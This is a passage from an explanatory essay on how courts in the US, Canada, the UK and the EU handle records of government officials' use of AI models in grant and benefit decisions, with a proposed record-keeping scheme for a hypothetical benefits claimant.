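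In the humanities grants case, the government first produced 27 documents, all from the NEH, as its whole record for cancelling more than 1,400 grants. None explained how the grants were chosen or mentioned ChatGPT. On 18 December 2025 Judge McMahon held that this record was incomplete and that she could not accept it "at face value", as Law & Crime's *‘Not optional or negotiable’* reports. The missing items included a shared spreadsheet edited by officials from several agencies, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. On 22 December, in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2025), she ordered a search of every agency involved in the decision, including messages on any app.

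The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which first revealed the use of ChatGPT. In July 2025, before the government produced them, McMahon had found that the grantees were not yet likely to win on their argument that DOGE lacked authority. The new evidence helped them win on that argument in May 2026.

In *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (Battista, 2024), an officer refused a study permit to Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering. She wanted to take a management degree in Canada so that she could run a production business. The file notes stated that the officer had used the Chinook software. Mehrara argued that the record should have included the officer's working notes from Chinook, any risk indicators it produced, and the spreadsheet in which it displayed her information. She did not ask the court to order their production,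 because the immigration department deletes all such material every day.

Justice Battista held that the record was complete without the deleted working notes and spreadsheet. He compared the notes to sticky notes, which the officer's final reasons had replaced. Nobody had flagged a risk indicator on Mehrara's file, and the spreadsheet only arranged information that was mostly held elsewhere. But he warned that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice" and that the record might be incomplete in another case, especially one with risk indicators. Mehrara still won, because the officer had ignored her detailed explanation of why she wanted the degree.

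### Why the results differed

American courts review the "whole record", including material the decision-makers considered only indirectly. Canadian courts start with the written reasons, and the claimant's grounds of challenge determine which other documents are relevant. Mehrara's main complaint was that the reasons did not fit her evidence, so Battista needed only the reasons and the evidence. A Canadian in Baker's position should therefore allege from the start that the model distorted the decision.

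The grantees alleged that officials had punished them for their views, which made the officials' motives part of the case. McMahon ruled in September 2025 that they could gather evidence beyond the administrative record because their claim was mainly about free speech. If Baker claimed only that his refusal was arbitrary, he could rely on her definition of the whole record, but it would be harder for him to rely on her orders letting the grantees question officials.

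The software also differed. Battista relied on evidence that Chinook did not rework or characterise an applicant's evidence. ChatGPT did so for every grant it classified, and a model that summarises Baker's medical file would too. Battista's reasoning therefore suggests that an agency should keep such a summary.

Paul Daly concludes in *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Administrative Law Matters) that Canadian applicants will learn little about government software through the courts unless the reasons given for a decision point to a problem. He suggests access-to-information requests and new legislation instead. An access request would not have helped Mehrara, though, because the department had already deleted the material.

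British agencies owe the court a duty of candour, though they do not have to file a fixed administrative record. In *Tweed v Parades Commission for Northern Ireland* (2006), a dispute over parade restrictions, Lord Bingham said an authority should ordinarily produce any document significant to its decision, because even a careful summary can distort. If an official relied on a model's summary of Baker's medical file, the agency should therefore produce both the summary and the file. If the agency has deleted the summary, candour would require it to admit this, but the court still could not see what the official read.

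### Whether prompts and drafts are privileged

An agency that kept its prompts and outputs might still refuse to hand them over. In the United States, the deliberative process privilege protects recommendations and drafts that officials exchange before a decision, so that officials can speak frankly. In *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), the D.C. Circuit held that such documents are not part of the administrative record, so an agency need not even list them as withheld.

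The government relied on *Oceana* in a 2025 case about cancelled medical research grants at the National Institutes of Health. The challengers wanted any documents showing that officials had used AI. Their only evidence was an anonymous quotation in a news article, which described a rule that staff must put every grant through an AI tool. *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Complete the Administrative Record* (Shumate, Foley and colleagues, 2025) argues that one anonymous quotation is not clear evidence, and that the quotation might concern new applications. It also compares internal deliberations to a law clerk's memo to a judge, which an appeals court never sees.

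Judge William Young granted the request for AI documents the same day, in his *Order on Motion to Complete the Administrative Record* (2025). He gave no reasons for granting it, so the order is weak authority on that point. He also ordered the government to produce forms and guidance that staff had used to identify grants, and wrote that "guidance" is not "deliberation". An agency's standing instructions to its model are much more like guidance than like a frank exchange between colleagues.

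McMahon rejected several claims of privilege in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (February 2026) and ordered the government to hand over 96 disputed documents. She held that the deliberative process privilege does not apply when the plaintiffs' claim is about why officials acted. Lawyers at DOGE had commented on some of the drafts, but they did not represent the NEH, and one had asked whether the NEH had consulted its own lawyer. Emails between non-lawyer officials were not privileged just because a lawyer might review the matter later. An agency therefore probably cannot protect its prompts by copying a lawyer into emails about them.

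None of these rulings settles whether a model's output is deliberative in an ordinary benefits case. An agency could argue that a model's draft is like a junior employee's draft, which the privilege often covers. But the privilege exists to let people speak frankly, and a model's output will be the same whether or not a court may later read it. Agencies also lose the privilege if they expressly adopt a document as their reasoning, and an official who signs a drafted letter has arguably done so. The privilege fits an official's own exploratory prompts better, so it may keep the most revealing evidence from Baker, such as a request for reasons to refuse him.

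In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil Co.*, an ordinary civil case, a magistrate judge treated an expert's AI prompts as part of her method. The expert, working for an environmental group, had used AI to pick out documents from Shell's files for closer study. The group argued that her prompts were protected "notes" and that she had used only search terms. The judge ordered the group to produce the prompts, partly because the expert's research assistant had mentioned them in a sworn statement. According to Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026), a district judge has put the order on hold while considering an objection. Prompts written by lawyers probably have more protection, since they may reveal legal strategy.

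### Trade secrets and supplier contracts

Suppliers may also treat their software as a trade secret, as in the Houston teachers' case. The EU's Court of Justice addressed the conflict between secrecy and explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), where a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used her data, which might include how different data would have changed the result. A mathematical formula alone would not be enough. If the credit agency considered some of the information a trade secret, it had to disclose it to the regulator or court, which would weigh the agency's interest in secrecy against the woman's right to an explanation.

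That right covers solely automated decisions, so it might not help Baker if an official genuinely reviewed his file. But the same solution would work in his case. A judge could look at confidential material privately, or allow only Baker's lawyers and experts to see it.

Agencies that buy a model often cannot disclose how the supplier trained it. The Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* gives the example of SweetREX, a tool running mainly on Google's Gemini that DOGE used to review more than a thousand sections of federal housing regulations. However, Baker needs the instructions, the input, the output and the agency's own tests much more than he needs the training data. The agency can keep all of these records itself. Its contract should let it disclose them to a court, identify the exact version in use and require the supplier to give notice before changing anything.

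### Existing duties in the United States

The Federal Records Act requires agencies to keep adequate documentation of their decisions. In its August 2026 *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, the National Archives and Records Administration explains how this requirement applies to AI inputs, outputs, audit trails and software. According to Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026), using AI does not in itself create a federal record; that depends on how officials create and use the material. FedScoop reports that officials need not keep material they produce when using AI for "personal convenience".

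According to *NARA says AI use doesn't automatically create federal records*, a summary by the software company Qflow, material is a record if someone used it for official business, relied on it in a decision, shared it, or built it into an agency system. On this reading, a recommendation that an official relied on to refuse Baker is a record, but search results and other outputs that nobody acts on are not. If a clerk ran Baker's file twice and discarded the approval, the agency might therefore have no duty under the Act to keep the best evidence that chance decided his claim.

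A court could still want that evidence. NARA's guidance expressly excludes the duty to preserve evidence for lawsuits, and a document can be part of what an official considered even if the Act did not require anyone to keep it. Some public bodies are stricter. The U.S. Army (2025) tells those in charge of its AI systems to capture prompts and generated content. King County, which includes Seattle, starts from the position that using generative AI creates records (*Records Management Guidance Generative AI*, 2026).

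OMB's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, focuses more on testing. It requires agencies to test high-impact AI before use, monitor the results and provide human oversight. Agencies had 365 days to document compliance, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, so the deadline passed in April 2026. According to the National Law Review, they must also offer affected people a remedy or appeal and publish any waivers with reasons. An agency that cannot adequately reduce a system's risks must stop using it. OMB's reporting guidance requires the separate inventory of AI uses to include retired systems and those run by contractors.

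These duties would produce useful evidence for Baker, but only if the agency classed its tool as high-impact. They also do not expressly require an agency to measure how often its model gives different answers to the same input. Some agencies know this happens. The Department of the Interior (2026), for example, told staff in a February policy that the same input may produce different outputs, and that more consistent output is not necessarily more reliable. An agency with a policy like that would struggle to convince a court that it had no reason to test for variation.

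### Existing duties in Canada and the European Union

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds most federal departments and covers systems that make decisions or support an official's decision. A department must publish an assessment that places the system at one of four impact levels, test it for bias, monitor its results and explain decisions to the people affected. If it buys proprietary software, it must keep the right to examine and test the software for audits and court cases. The government amended the directive in June 2025 and gave departments a year to bring existing systems into line with the new requirements. The directive would cover a model that recommends refusing a benefit, but the immigration department says Chinook neither decides nor recommends, which helps explain why the department could treat Chinook's working material as disposable.

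Under the EU's AI Act, AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits is high-risk. Suppliers must build these systems to log events automatically, and agencies must keep the logs they control for at least six months. An amending law postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Six months may be too short for a disputed claim, so an agency should keep the logs at least until the time for any appeal has passed.

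Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision need not be solely automated, so the right could apply to a refusal that an official signed. The postponement does not mention Article 86, but it covers the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Because Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, it may have little effect before December 2027.

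### A record at three levels

None of these duties was designed for the claims Baker might bring. To prepare for them, an agency would need records about the system, the whole caseload and his case. The following list is an inference from the court decisions.

| Level | What to keep | Legal question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model version, settings and instructions, with dates | Did the agency know that it had changed its approach? |
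| System | Reasons for choosing this model for this task | Was it reasonable to rely on the tool? |
| System | Repeat and rewording tests, including bad results | Did the agency consider an important aspect of the problem? |
| System | Error limits, set before testing | Did the test results support the decision to use the model? |
| Caseload | Regular audits of a random sample | Is the model still suitable? |
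| Caseload | Outcomes in matched cases | Did like cases receive different treatment, and why? |
| Caseload | Approval rates before and after each change | Did the agency depart from its practice without explanation? |
| Case | Input, output and settings | What did the official have in front of them? |
| Case | What the official read and checked | Did the official consider the evidence? |
| Case | The official's own reason, written before signing | Is the stated reason genuine, and did it exist at the time? |

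An agency should set its error limits before it tests the model, because otherwise it could adjust them to fit the results. Suppose it decides to let officials see recommendations only if two runs disagree on fewer than 2 percent of files. It runs 1,000 files twice and finds 12 disagreements. The estimated disagreement rate is 1.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.6 to 2.1 percent. Because the interval extends above 2 percent, the agency cannot be confident that it has met its limit, and should either test more files or say why it accepts the uncertainty. No court has said what disagreement rate would be low enough.

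Caseload records can show changes that no individual official would notice. If an agency refused 40 percent of 2,000 claims before an update and 46 percent of 2,000 claims after it, the difference is probably not due to chance. If the mix of claims were similar and nothing had really changed, the two rates would differ by more than about three percentage points only one time in twenty. The agency would then have to find out whether the claims, the rules or the model had changed. If it had recorded the date of each update, it could check the model first.

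Matched cases matter most for Baker, because the agency is the only party that can search every claimant's file. It could look for people of about the same age with the same condition, work history and physical limits, then have a person examine any pair with different outcomes. The agency should also count how often officials reject the model's approvals and how often they reject its refusals. In *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense*, the law firm Sidley reads the grants ruling as a warning that superficial human review may offer little protection. It recommends documenting who may write prompts, who must check the outputs and who is responsible for the decision.

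### A specimen entry for Baker

An entry for Baker's claim might look like this. The details beyond those in the original example are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Recommend an outcome and draft reasons |
| Model | Version dated 3 February; instructions no. 7, in use since 2 May |
| Settings | Supplier's defaults; temperature cannot be changed |
| Input | Application and 61 pages of medical records; exact copy saved |
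| Output | Refuse in four runs, approve in one; all five saved |
| Read before seeing the output | Application; doctor's report, page 14; examination report, page 22 |
| Checked | Ten-minute standing limit is correct. Draft gave 15 years of driving; corrected to 20 |
| Proposed decision | Refuse |
| Official's reason | Page 22 records that he can sit for six hours, so he can do seated work |
| Why not follow the approving run | It treated the standing limit as ruling out all work and ignored page 22 |
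| Similar claims | Adams, approved 12 March under instructions no. 6. Supervisor to compare both files before any letter goes out |

This entry would be good evidence against the claim that chance decided Baker's case. The official read the evidence before seeing the recommendation, corrected a mistake and gave a reason that does not depend on which output appeared first. Because the official wrote the reason before signing, it is not an after-the-fact justification.

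The same entry makes the difference between Adams and Baker harder to defend. The two files contain the same relevant evidence, so the reason for refusing Baker also applies to Adams. The supervisor might decide that Adams's approval was a mistake, or that Baker should be approved too. She might also find that the new instructions unintentionally made the agency stricter. The agency should find the explanation before sending the letter.

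An agency might add automatically collected data to the record, such as how long the official had each document open. In the medical research case, Young refused to add metadata (data about when and how people created or handled documents) to the record, although he let the challengers ask for it again for their other claims. An agency that wants to use such data to prove that officials read their files should include it in the record. It should also expect claimants to use the data, since evidence that an official had a 61-page file open for 40 seconds would help Baker a great deal.

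### Models that no longer exist

A supplier may withdraw a model before a case reaches court, so that nobody can rerun Baker's file on it. A rerun is less important if the agency saved the original output, because the court mainly needs to know what the official saw. But if the dispute is about how often the model would have given a different answer, the court must rely on tests the agency ran before the withdrawal, because nobody can run new ones.

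Before switching models, an agency should run the same sample of files through the old and new versions and keep both sets of results. It should also rerun any files already in dispute while the old version is still available. An agency that uses an open model can store a complete copy, along with the software and details of the computer chips it ran on. An agency that uses a hosted commercial model usually cannot, because the supplier never provides the model to customers.

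### Cost and privacy

Storing the text costs little. A 61-page medical file might take up 250 kilobytes as plain text, so a million files would need about 250 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Running the model repeatedly on each file costs more. If each file contains 50,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and the supplier charges $3 per million tokens, five runs cost 75 cents per file, or $750,000 for a million claims.

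The officials' time would cost far more than either. If each entry took ten minutes to write, a million claims would require about 167,000 hours, roughly the annual work of 83 full-time employees. A ten-minute entry would also use up over 40 percent of the 23 minutes that the Home Office's AI summary tool saved per asylum case. An agency could reduce the cost by capturing technical details automatically and asking officials to write only what they checked and why they decided as they did. It could keep full records for recommendations and refusals but only a sample of those for minor tasks, such as correcting spelling in a letter.

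Keeping everything also creates a privacy risk, because the logs would contain a second copy of people's medical histories. The agency can reduce this risk by storing a reference to the original file instead of a copy, as long as the original cannot change and the log identifies exactly which pages the model received.

### When the record becomes a ritual

Officials under pressure may fill in these entries without doing the work they describe, as apparently happened with the verification notice on Kémy Adé's letter. An agency could easily produce thousands of entries stating that an official had "reviewed and agreed with" the recommendation, and could even have a model write them.

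The design of the form can make this worse. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, staff who disagreed with SweetREX's recommendations had to justify their disagreement in writing, because the agency presumed the recommendations were correct. This makes agreeing less work than disagreeing, so a high rate of agreement is poor evidence that the recommendations are right. An agency should ask officials to record their provisional view before they see the model's, and to give a reason whether they agree or disagree with it.

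The agency could also test how well its officials check drafts. It could put one deliberate error, such as a wrong age or a missing standing limit, into each of 100 drafts, and remove any that remain before the letters go out. If officials catch 95 of the errors, a signed statement that someone checked Baker's draft is fairly good evidence that they did. If officials catch only 40, the statement is very weak evidence, however complete the rest of the record looks.
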